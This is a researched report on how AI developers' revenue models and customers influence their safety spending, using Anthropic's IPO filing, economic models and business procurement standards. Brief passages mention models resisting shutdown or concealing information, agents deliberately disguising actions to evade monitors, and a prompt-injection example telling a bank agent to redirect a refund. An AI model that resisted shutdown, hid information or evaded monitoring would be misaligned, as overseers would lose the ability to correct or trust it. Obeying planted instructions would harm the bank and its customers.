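# How revenue model and customer base shape AI developers' spending on safety

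## How AI developers earn money and what counts as safety spending

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI make competing models. All of them put some money, staff time and computing power into preventing harm from their systems, which this report calls safety spending. Developers fund much of the world's AI safety work themselves, so it matters what their customers reward. A bank that uses a model to read loan applications and a teenager who chats with one for free want different protections, and a company that advertises next to the teenager's conversation wants others.

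It is unclear how much customers' demands change what developers spend on safety. It is even less clear whether the money goes towards preventing the gravest risks, such as mass harm from systems that act against human intentions, which few customers would think to ask about. Answering these questions requires knowing who pays each developer and how to identify safety spending in its accounts. Information about who pays is incomplete, and information about safety spending is even poorer.

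### Four revenue models

A revenue model is the way a developer earns its money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes the company's business as a mix of advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. An enterprise customer is a company or public body that buys AI for its own work or builds products on it. An API lets a customer's software call a model, and the developer usually bills by the amount of text processed. Enterprise offerings and APIs serve mainly organisations, so they can both be counted as sales to businesses. Developers also sell through cloud platforms, the large computing services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer other companies' models alongside their own.

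A student might subscribe to Claude Pro, which costs $20 a month according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches technology companies. If she asks for help with an essay and gets an invented reference, she loses an evening and perhaps some marks. Her only real remedy is to cancel, which costs the developer $20 a month. A chatbot that encourages her in a dangerous plan may do much greater harm, out of all proportion to the fee, and she may not see it as a failure at the time.

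By contrast, a shop that advertises in ChatGPT's free tier is paying to reach people who mostly pay nothing themselves. The shop loses money if nobody clicks, and its reputation suffers if its ad for running shoes appears beside a conversation about suicide. A wrong answer to a user doesn't hurt the shop unless enough users lose trust and leave.

Business customers can lose much more on a single error. An insurer might use a model to read medical records and draft policies. Sacra cites a case in which the consultancy PwC reported cutting an underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But if the model misreads a record, the insurer sells a policy at the wrong price and pays the claims for years. The developer's fee for that work may be a few cents. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) that its Opus 5.5 model reads and $20 per million that it writes.

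A hospital that already keeps its records on Amazon's cloud can buy Claude there, through a service called Bedrock. If patient data leaks or the model stops working, the hospital has to answer to its patients and the regulator. It complains first to Amazon, which has its own reputation to protect and other models to offer.

### Who pays each developer

The most reliable revenue figures come from audited accounts, which an outside accountant has checked, followed by figures that a company states about itself, and then by estimates from analysts and journalists. Anthropic is the only developer with a recent, detailed breakdown of revenue, because on 26 October 2026 it filed a Form S-1, the document that a company must give the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It amended the filing on 2 November to add results up to the end of September. US rules require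 audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year, so Anthropic's total for 2025 is more reliable than its figures for 2026.

OpenAI has published no such document. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the most useful figure in an Associated Press interview, reported in April in *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026).

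| Developer | Latest revenue mix | Period | Standing of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 79% usage-based fees, 21% subscriptions (Sacra) | January to September 2026 | From a securities filing; part-year figures need no audit |
| OpenAI | 40% from business customers, with half expected by the end of 2026 (O'Brien) | April 2026 | Company-stated |
| OpenAI, advertising only | $1 billion a year at the current rate (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Company-stated |
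| Google, Microsoft, Meta | No split of AI revenue by kind of customer | – | Audited accounts cover the whole group |
| xAI | No split by kind of customer | – | Now part of SpaceX |

Reports during 2026 often put Anthropic's revenue at about 80% from businesses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, attributes $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of the year to enterprise customers who pay by consumption. But the filing, as Sacra breaks it down, separates revenue by how customers pay, not by who they are. Treating usage revenue as business revenue understates the business share by leaving out, for example, a law firm's Team plan seats, which count as subscriptions, and overstates it by including hobbyists who pay by the token. Nobody outside the company can calculate the net effect.

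Businesses probably account for more than three quarters of Anthropic's revenue. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026, and together they made up 74% of revenue. Hardly any private person spends that much on a chatbot. The remaining 26% came from around 40 million smaller customers, some of which must be small firms. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gave a business share of 85% before the filing, which is consistent with this estimate. About 80% is a reasonable working figure, though Anthropic did not report it.

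A business customer may itself serve consumers. Companies that build a writing tool or a homework helper on Claude pay Anthropic by usage and count as enterprise customers, though members of the public are the ones exposed to a bad answer. Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated. Sacra puts the five largest customers at about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, with none above 10%. Anthropic probably gives more weight to what those five want than to the preferences of several million subscribers.

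Friar and a colleague declined to tell the Associated Press OpenAI's total sales, so the 40% she cited is a share of an unstated sum. She also said that about 95% of ChatGPT's users, then more than 900 million a week, pay nothing. Most of the people ChatGPT could harm are therefore not paying customers, and OpenAI earns money from them only to the extent that advertisers pay to reach them.

The other four developers present a different problem. Google, Microsoft and Meta publish audited accounts every year, but these also cover search engines, office software and social networks, and they do not divide AI income by type of buyer. Broadly, Meta earns almost all its income from advertising, Microsoft sells mostly to organisations, and Google does a great deal of both. All three have large businesses outside AI that an AI scandal could damage, and a breakdown of AI revenue alone would not show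 this incentive to avoid one. xAI, which develops the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Kahn lists the combined company, under the name SpaceXAI, among the suppliers from which Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power, so part of SpaceXAI's income comes from a competitor.

Comparisons are also harder because companies can record sales through cloud platforms in different ways. Suppose a hospital pays $100 for Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20 (the split is invented for the example). According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic would record the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a sales and marketing cost. A company that recorded only what it received would report $80 in revenue. O'Brien reports that OpenAI executives have suggested Anthropic's method inflates its total. Both methods are legal, but the choice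 affects any estimate of safety spending as a share of revenue, because the same safety budget is a smaller share of $100 than of $80.

AI companies' revenue is often given as a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI's $1 billion run rate from advertising means that ads were bringing in over $80 million a month in late August. It is not the total earned from ads, which OpenAI had been selling for less than 200 days. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October, while its recorded revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion.

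### Product safety, reliability and catastrophic-risk research

"Safety" covers several kinds of work that have different buyers. One is product safety, which prevents harm from products now in use. A team that finds and closes accounts used for romance scams does only product safety, and most of the people it protects have no relationship with the developer.

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its user or operator intended. Training a model to stop inventing court cases, for example, is reliability work. In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors about fabricated outputs, changing usage limits and the retirement of older models, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Fabricated outputs are an obvious concern for a developer because customers who receive them know whom to blame. Some people would not call reliability a form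 of safety, and they may be right about a model that drafts marketing copy, but that view is harder to defend when the same model handles medical records.

Catastrophic-risk research aims to prevent mass harm from people who misuse AI or from systems that act against human intentions. It includes experiments that test whether a model will hide information from its overseers. It also includes most research on alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. According to Sacra, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models may resist shutdown or conceal information, and that the resulting liabilities could exceed its insurance. No customer has yet suffered such a catastrophe, and a large enough one would mainly harm people who are not customers.

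Some work fits more than one class. One example is a monitor for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A software company wants the monitor because an agent might delete its customer database by mistake. A monitor built for that purpose is reliability work, and the company will pay for it. The same monitor might also catch an agent that is deliberately working around its instructions, which is what catastrophic-risk researchers worry about. However, a monitor tuned to catch honest mistakes may miss an agent that deliberately makes its actions look normal, and a customer who has never encountered such an agent has little reason to pay for the extra testing needed to catch one.

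A project's purpose describes only part of what it does. When a developer reports spending heavily on "safety", it may mean closing scam accounts, reducing wrong answers, or doing research whose benefit no current customer would notice.

### Why safety spending is hard to see

US accounting rules do not require companies to report what they spend on safety. Companies sort their costs by function, usually into cost of revenue (the cost of serving customers), research and development, sales and marketing, and general administration. Safety spending can fall into any of these categories.

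The published breakdowns of Anthropic's finances contain no figure for safety spending, though the company has as much reason as any developer to report one. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation, legally bound to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Sacra, Kahn and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, between them give figures for revenue, computing costs, stock-based pay, purchase commitments and charitable donations. Google, Microsoft and Meta each report research and development as one expense, and OpenAI files no public accounts.

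Most catastrophic-risk work would fall under research. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for developing future models at $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The accounts would look the same whether 1% of that ($97 million) or 10% ($970 million) went to safety experiments. Much of the spending also pays for usefulness and safety at once. A training run that teaches a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and may make it less dangerous, and no fact determines how much of the cost belongs to each.

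Even the $9.7 billion is doubtful. Sacra puts Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expense, for research and for serving customers together, at $18.8 billion over nine months and $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That leaves only about $8.9 billion for the first half, less than Kahn's figure for just part of that expense. Kahn's number may be the entire research budget, including salaries, but that is a guess. Careful readers of a 240,000-word filing have come away with incompatible figures for the company's largest cost, so there is not much hope of extracting a smaller one that the company never set out to report.

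The cost of serving customers also includes some routine safety spending. Many developers run guardrails, which are filters or rules around a model that block or flag unwanted inputs, outputs or actions, and each check uses some computing power. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue at $2.4 billion for the half-year. If guardrails accounted for 5% of that, they would cost $120 million, which would appear in the accounts only as part of the cost of revenue.

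Support and staff costs are a third place where safety spending can appear. The person who reads a report about a threatening conversation may work in customer support, a legal department or a specialist team, and her salary is recorded under whichever one employs her. Part of her pay may be in shares. Rijo reports $2.2 billion of stock-based compensation at Anthropic for the half-year, across a staff of about 5,300, and safety researchers receive some portion of it. Sacra also mentions roughly $2 billion of charges in the third quarter for matching donations. If any of those donations go to outside groups that study AI risk, they would fund catastrophic-risk research that isn't recorded as research spending.

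Some of the cost of safety is lost revenue, which companies don't record as an expense. O'Brien reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected customers because of its apparent skill at breaking into computer systems. That decision cost Anthropic whatever other customers would have paid. Enforcing rules on customers also reduces revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or its commercial terms contributed 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of it concerns safety, since a breach of commercial terms may harm only Anthropic, but strict enforcement could plausibly cost more than many safety teams do.

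The written parts of a filing do not make up for the missing numbers. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) points out that the company treats such harms as possible costs to itself and does not count the harm its products could do to everyone else. It adds that the company's statements about public benefit describe effort rather than results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks the filing tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal business and plays down how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). A company has reason to do that when it addresses investors and to stress its sacrifices when it addresses regulators or recruits, so neither kind of statement is good evidence of the size of its safety budget.

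### From a customer's loss to a developer's budget

If customers shape safety spending, they do so in four steps: a failure harms the customer, the customer demands protection, the demand puts some of the developer's revenue at risk, and the developer spends money to keep that revenue. For example, the insurer that sold a mispriced policy traces the loss to the model and insists on better accuracy when its contract comes up for renewal. Anthropic then assigns engineers to the problem to keep the account.

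The loss has to fall on the customer. When it falls on someone outside the sale, economists call it an externality, a cost that the price doesn't include. If the insurer's model wrongly turns down applicants, the applicants bear most of the harm, and the insurer may never find out. Scam victims and nearly everyone harmed in a catastrophe are also outside the sale.

Customers may not demand safer models even when they bear the loss themselves. A student given an invented reference may not notice it, or may decide that checking references is her own job. Customers also have to know what to ask for. Asking for fewer errors is much simpler than asking for evidence that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being monitored.

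How much revenue a developer could lose depends on how easily its customers can leave. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or stop with little or no notice. According to Sacra, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September 2026, which is less than it earned in the third quarter alone. In theory, this gives business customers strong bargaining power. But Anthropic has been trying to move them into multi-year deals that offer lower prices in return for minimum payments, and customers who sign these deals have less bargaining power.

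Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Sacra relays a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. If most lost revenue results from price, performance or rivalry, a developer will sensibly spend on those problems first, and safety will get what is left unless it also improves performance.

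Finally, the developer decides how to respond to a complaint. It can improve the engineering, but it can also offer a discount, add a disclaimer or use a contract clause to move liability to the customer. Investors' money can also pay for safety work. Anthropic's computing costs alone were 251% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2025, so it relied on investors to cover the shortfall. By June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Both figures come from Rijo's account of the filing. A company in that position can fund research that no customer wants. Customers still influence the company, mostly because investors value it by the revenue they expect later.

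Developers may also spend on safety for other reasons. Laws and lawsuits can force them to, and founders or staff may care about the risks. These causes are hard to separate, as Anthropic's case shows. Anthropic depends more heavily on business customers than OpenAI does, but O'Brien reports that a group of former OpenAI leaders founded it in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. They had that aim before the company had any customers; according to Rijo, its first year of commercial sales was 2023.

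## An economic model of when safety pays

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how customers' losses affect a developer's safety budget. In the model, one developer supplies several companies that compete with each other, an arrangement close to the API business. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate what any real company spends, but it distinguishes the features of a customer base that should change a developer's safety spending from those that should not.

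### Why a provider that pays for no accidents still invests

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' running costs, but it sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which loses the agency money or damages its reputation. The agencies are the clients, and the developer is the provider. The model leaves out advertisers because they buy an audience. It also leaves out the contract terms and certificates that real business buyers ask for.

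The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each client then bargains with the provider over the access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety data of its own to add, perhaps by training the model further on past conversations. Finally, the clients compete for customers. Everyone maximises profit and foresees how the others will respond.

In the simplest form, accidents add b/n^β to a client's cost for each unit it sells, where n is the amount of safety data, b is the accident cost with one unit of data, and β sets how fast this cost falls as data grow. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost. Tsoy takes this form from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grow.

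The client and the provider both contribute data, so the full version replaces n with the total k + n^ρ, where k is the client's data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data are less relevant to any one client. If ρ is 0.5, 25 units of the provider's data help a travel agency as much as 5 units of its own.

Tsoy assumes that the provider bears none of the accident costs. An agency that gives bad advice has to compensate the traveller, and nobody blames the company that trained the model. The provider still spends on safety, because a safer model is worth more to clients and bargaining gives the provider part of that value. If extra safety training saves an agency $1,000 a year and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agency pays the provider about $500 more a year. With ten such agencies as clients, the provider earns about $5,000 more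 a year from the same training run.

### How much each side spends

A client adds safety data until the next unit costs as much as it saves. The total at which it stops is

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider's contribution, n^ρ, is already larger than k_m, the client adds nothing. Otherwise it makes up the difference. The provider's own level is

n_s = (mφ(Mq∗/B)ρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
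| --- | --- | --- |
| m | Number of competing clients | 10 |
| γ | How similar the clients' products are, from 0 to 1 (it affects A, B and q∗) | 0.5 |
| φ | The provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| ρ | How well the provider's data transfer to a client's task | 0.5 |
| β | How fast accident costs fall as data grow | 1 |
| b | Accident cost per unit sold with one unit of data | bA/λ = 100 |
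| A | Fall in a client's profit when its cost per unit sold rises by one | bA/λ = 100 |
| λ, λ_p | Price of a unit of safety data for a client and for the provider | Equal |
| M, q∗ | Market size, and a client's sales per consumer with an ideally trained model | Cancel out |
| B | Fall in a client's profit when the fee per unit sold rises by one | Depends on the type of fee |

The provider chooses n_s when n_s is above 1 and n_s^ρ is at most k_m. The second condition means that clients still have a reason to add data or are just at the point of stopping. The 1 stands for the safety training the model already has, so a level of 6.25 means buying 5.25 new units. If the formula gives less than 1, the provider buys nothing. If n_s^ρ would exceed k_m, the provider does all the safety work and follows a different formula.

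The ratio Mq∗/B is what the provider gains for each dollar that a fee costs the client, and it depends on how the client pays. Tsoy compares a "token-based" fee, which rises with use, with a "subscription-based" fee, which is a lump sum that a business pays on top of the bare computing cost of its use. "Subscription-based" does not refer here to a consumer plan such as Claude Pro.

With a lump sum, the provider gains exactly what the client gives up, so the ratio of the provider's gain to the client's loss is 1. A per-token fee also raises the client's cost per sale, so the client loses some business to rivals. In the example, the ratio is (2−γ)(2+γ(m−1)) / [2(2+γ(m−2))] = 9.75/12 = 0.8125, so the client loses about $1.23 for every dollar the provider receives.

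Each client aims for a total of √100 = 10. Under lump-sum fees, the provider chooses a level of (10 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5)² = 2.5² = 6.25. Under per-token fees, it chooses (2.5 × 0.8125)², or about 4.1. The level that would maximise the combined profit of the provider and all its clients is (10 × 0.5)² = 25, which doesn't depend on bargaining power or the type of fee. Since √6.25 = 2.5 is well below 10, n_s is the right formula.

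| Arrangement | Provider's level | Worth to each client | Each client adds | Total per client | Cost of all new data (price of one unit = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-token fees | 4.1 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10 | 82.8 |
| Lump-sum fees | 6.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 80.3 |
| Provider raised to 25, clients still competing | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 74 |
| Industry optimum | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 24 |

The total is 10 in the first three rows. When the provider does less, its clients make up the difference, so the travellers' chatbot is equally safe, but the industry wastes money collecting similar data ten times. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees, which give the weaker incentive in this model. Its move towards multi-year contracts with minimum payments might strengthen that incentive a little, since a minimum payment works partly like a lump sum.

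The formula for n_s doesn't contain b, so the cost of clients' accidents has no effect on what the provider spends, as long as clients add data of their own. In this range, an extra unit of data from the provider prevents no further accidents. It only saves clients from buying some data themselves, and the value of that saving depends on the price of data. A developer that sells to hospitals would therefore spend no more than one that sells to marketing agencies, and the hospitals would add the extra data themselves. This is a problem for the idea that having cautious customers leads a developer to spend more on safety.

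The result assumes that clients can add safety themselves. Many businesses that use an API can write instructions and install filters but lack the data or skill to retrain a model. If clients could add nothing, the provider's level under lump-sum fees would become (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ)), which does depend on b. In the example, the level would rise to about 40, but each client's total protection would fall from 10 to 6.3. Both cases probably exist at once. A hospital can build its own check on drug doses, but it can't easily find out whether a model hides information from its overseers.

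### What competition does

Clients in the example aim for twice the total that would maximise the industry's profit. A client that cuts its accident costs can sell more at its rivals' expense, and $3 of every $4 it gains this way comes out of their profits. If the ten agencies acted as one company, they would spend less on safety. When Tsoy counts consumers' gains from buying the product alongside profits, the best level in the example is about 9.7, so competition comes close to it. But this measure leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

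More competition can reduce safety. As the number of clients grows, each earns less and has less to gain from a safer product, so k_m falls. Making the clients' products more alike also reduces their safety spending at first. With ten clients, spending starts to rise again only when γ reaches about 0.9, where the products are almost interchangeable.

The provider underinvests because it pays the whole cost of its safety data and keeps only part of the benefit. At a level of 6.25, one more unit would save the ten clients twice its cost. The provider would receive half of that saving, just enough to cover the cost, so it adds no more. The clients would gain by paying it to do more, but each bargains alone, after the provider has done the training, and none has a reason to pay extra for something it will get anyway.

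If φ were 1, a provider that charged lump sums would choose 25 without outside pressure. When customers have more bargaining power, they pay lower fees and the provider has less reason to invest. Customers who can easily leave also pay lower fees in this model, but they don't get more safety. Tsoy has customers bargain only over price. The conclusion could change if they bargained over safety itself, for example by making a test result a condition of the contract.

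### Identical clients and a single provider

Tsoy's appendix allows for differences between clients. If β is 1 and everything else is equal, a client whose accidents cost 100 times as much wants ten times as much safety data. Under lump-sum fees, the provider's level of safety data stays the same as before, as long as even the least demanding client adds some. When only some clients add data, the provider's level depends on the mix of clients and has no simple formula. This is probably the usual case for a developer whose customers range from banks to hobbyists.

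The assumption of a single provider is harder to defend. Tsoy argues that rival providers would change fees but not safety spending, because rivals give clients a better alternative when bargaining over fees but don't change the value of another unit of safety data. This argument holds only if clients face some obstacle to switching, since providers would otherwise undercut each other until none of them earned anything from serving clients. The argument also leaves out competition to release a model first.

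Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study that omitted decision. In their model, two developers each choose whether to release a technology now or test it privately first. A developer that goes first with a safe product keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows. If private testing would reveal every danger and releasing immediately would lose money on average, the two developers would earn the most in total by waiting, yet each may release early for fear of coming second. Early release becomes more likely as the advantage of going first grows and as the two technologies become more alike. When private tests are less reliable, each developer may instead wait for the other to discover the dangers at its own expense.

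Both models could be right about the same company. A developer might improve its chatbot's legal advice because clients will pay for it, but still cut short testing of its next AI model because a competitor is about to release one.

### Safety that makes a model less useful

Tsoy assumes that extra safety data never make the AI model worse at its job. Each client has already chosen the balance of caution and usefulness that costs it least, and more data only bring the model closer to that balance. The assumption is reasonable for preventing bad legal advice, which no travel agency wants its model to give. It is less reasonable for training a model to refuse questions about dangerous chemicals, because some of the people asking are chemists who need the answers for their work.

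*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption. It considers an established company and a newcomer that each divide their training data between teaching a model to perform well and teaching it to be safe, two aims that partly conflict. The established company faces closer scrutiny and must meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation, so it has to give up some performance. As a result, a newcomer with limited data can match an established company with unlimited data.

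The newcomer's advantage can be large even when the established company has limited data. Using a published estimate of how language models improve with data, Jagadeesan and colleagues find a middle range in which the newcomer's data need to grow only as the 0.75 power of the established company's. If the established company collects 16 times as much data, the newcomer needs 8 times as much to keep up. As the two companies' safety standards get closer, this advantage shrinks and the newcomer's need for data rises steeply. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that closer scrutiny of large companies may help competition but start a race to the bottom on safety among smaller ones.

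Their users all choose the AI that performs best, so none of them pays for safety, and a company provides it only to avoid a scandal. In Tsoy's model, every client pays for safety because it bears the cost of accidents. Businesses that use AI for their own work are probably closer to Tsoy's clients, at least for errors that cost them money. The assumption that users choose on performance alone fits a consumer who picks a chatbot for its answers, or a business that finds its supplier's refusals a nuisance.

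### When weak rules reduce safety

A legal minimum on the clients' finished products can't reduce safety in Tsoy's model. A minimum below k_m changes nothing, since clients already exceed it. A higher one makes them spend more on safety, although a very strict one might make them give up the technology. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a different result with a similar pair of companies, a general developer that builds a model and a specialist that adapts it for sale.

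In the worked case, revenue equals the safety level of the final product, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the companies share revenue equally, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.50. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49 and the companies still share revenue equally, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to add the full 0.49. The developer's profit then rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Safety also falls to 0.49 if the companies renegotiate their shares to maximise their joint profit.

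Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Part of the difference is visible in the formulas: Tsoy's clients have a safety target and make up for whatever the provider leaves out, while the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds the same amount of safety however safe the original is. In that model, without regulation, any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue. A weak rule prevents that loss because it obliges the specialist to fill the gap. Whether a weak rule would backfire in practice therefore depends on whether business customers check a model and correct its weaknesses or just add their usual filters.

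Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist a level of 1, the product reaches 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than either did without rules. Without rules, each company wanted the other to add more safety but couldn't rely on a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

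### Harm that no buyer pays for

Tsoy restricts the model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risk. The equations also require accident costs to be small compared with a client's profit margin, so they don't apply to an accident that would ruin the client. The more basic limit is that b includes only costs that fall on the client.

Suppose a haulage company uses an AI agent to schedule its fuel tankers, and each year there is a 1% chance of an error that causes a fire. The fire would cost the company $2 million and nearby residents $50 million, which the residents could not recover.

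| | Loss if the fire happens | Expected loss per year | Value of halving the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | $2 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| People nearby | $50 million | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Everyone | $52 million | $520,000 | $260,000 |

A safer agent that halved the risk for $60,000 a year would save everyone combined more than it cost. The company wouldn't buy it, because the company itself would save only $10,000. It may know about the danger to its neighbours and regret it, but a competitor that doesn't buy the safer agent can charge less.

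A large customer base doesn't close this gap. A developer with a thousand such clients could collect at most $10 million a year for the improvement, and about $5 million if it captured half of the clients' savings. If the improvement cost $50 million a year to provide, no developer would supply it for profit, even though it would be worth $260 million to everyone combined.

Liability law can turn harm to others into a cost for the buyer, which in Tsoy's terms raises b. If a court would make the haulage company pay the full $52 million, halving the risk would be worth $260,000 to it, and it would buy the safer agent. Moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fee, which the provider raises to cover it. Liability also gives less incentive for safety when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A haulage company worth $5 million has little reason to worry about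 the rest of a $52 million loss.

Choi and colleagues point out that full liability isn't always best either, because consumers may benefit from a technology beyond what they pay for it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm might then release too little. In their single-developer case, the best liability is the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is this extra consumer benefit divided by the developer's profit. If the benefit equals the profit, the developer should pay for half of the harm.

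The gap is widest for catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For a city of a million people, that comes to $100 billion. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than it has, so it would pay at most $10 million to remove a 1% chance of being wiped out. It would pay even less for a safer model, because that would protect it only from its own accidents and not from what other companies do with their models.

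Developers face the same problem with each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more companies shifts them towards speed. Above a certain number of competitors, the companies keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

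## What business customers require before they buy

In Tsoy's model, clients bargain with the developer only over a fee. Real banks and hospitals also ask for documents, test results and promises, and can refuse to buy without them. A developer has to pay people to meet these requests, so they are the most direct way business customers could raise safety spending.

Suppose a US bank with $40 billion in assets wants to use Claude to draft replies to customers who dispute card payments. If that goes well, it plans to let an agent issue refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. The manager who wants the tool needs approval from the bank's security, legal and risk departments before buying it.

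### The security questionnaire

The security department first sends the developer a long questionnaire about where the developer stores the bank's data, which employees and subcontractors can read it, and how soon the developer would report a breach. Companies developed such questionnaires for buying ordinary software, so the questions are mostly about data and access.

To answer them, the developer needs engineers who run the security controls, staff who keep the evidence, and an outside auditor. Buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 report, and few inspect the developer's systems themselves. In the report, an independent accounting firm compares the company's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over several months,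 for example by picking 25 employees who left and checking that the company closed their accounts on time.

Some buyers also ask about ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AgentCertified, which offers a rival certificate, classes it as a management-system standard. An auditor checks that the company has made someone responsible for AI risks, assesses how its systems affect people, and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two companies whose models have very different error rates can both pass.

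AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance, wrote it for AI agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) counts 50 requirements, which arc42's *AIUC-1* sorts into data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Testers attack the agent, running more than 5,000 simulated attacks according to AgentInsured, a promotional site. Many of these are probably attempts at prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions for the agent in material it reads. A tester might hide a line in a customer's letter telling the bank's agent to send $200 to a different account. Auditors from BSI, the British standards body, separately assess the applicant's governance, policies and controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI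 Certification*. Documents alone can be enough to meet some of the safety and society requirements.

| Standard | What the auditor examines | Who audits | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | Security controls and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | An accounting firm | Whether the model's answers are right or harmless |
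| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, responsibilities, and risk and impact assessments | A certification body | Whether a particular model is safe |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the controls around it | Testers, and auditors such as BSI | How the underlying model behaves in other products |

AI Era's *AIUC-1* lists UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs as certified companies. They sell finished agents for office work, customer service and voice calls. If an agent built on Claude fails a test, its seller can add a filter and try again, and Anthropic may never hear about it. This resembles Tsoy's model, in which clients add whatever safety the provider leaves out.

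### Bank rules on model risk

The risk department has to decide whether the model is good enough for the job. Banks had formal methods for this before chatbots existed, because one faulty credit-scoring formula can lead to thousands of bad lending decisions. Regulators call this process model risk management. A bank checks that a model's logic is sound, compares its results with actual outcomes, and monitors it in use.

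In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, revised its guidance on model risk management with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces a text from 2011 and covers products from outside suppliers, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore applies to a bank's old formula for spotting card fraud but not to Claude. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is voluntary, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

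In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, however simple the technology. A basic agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. For the card disputes, a member of staff could approve each reply before it is sent. The refund agent might run on its own while someone monitors it and can stop it. If it handled 2,000 refunds a day, a fault that approved every claim in full could cost the bank $400,000 in a day.

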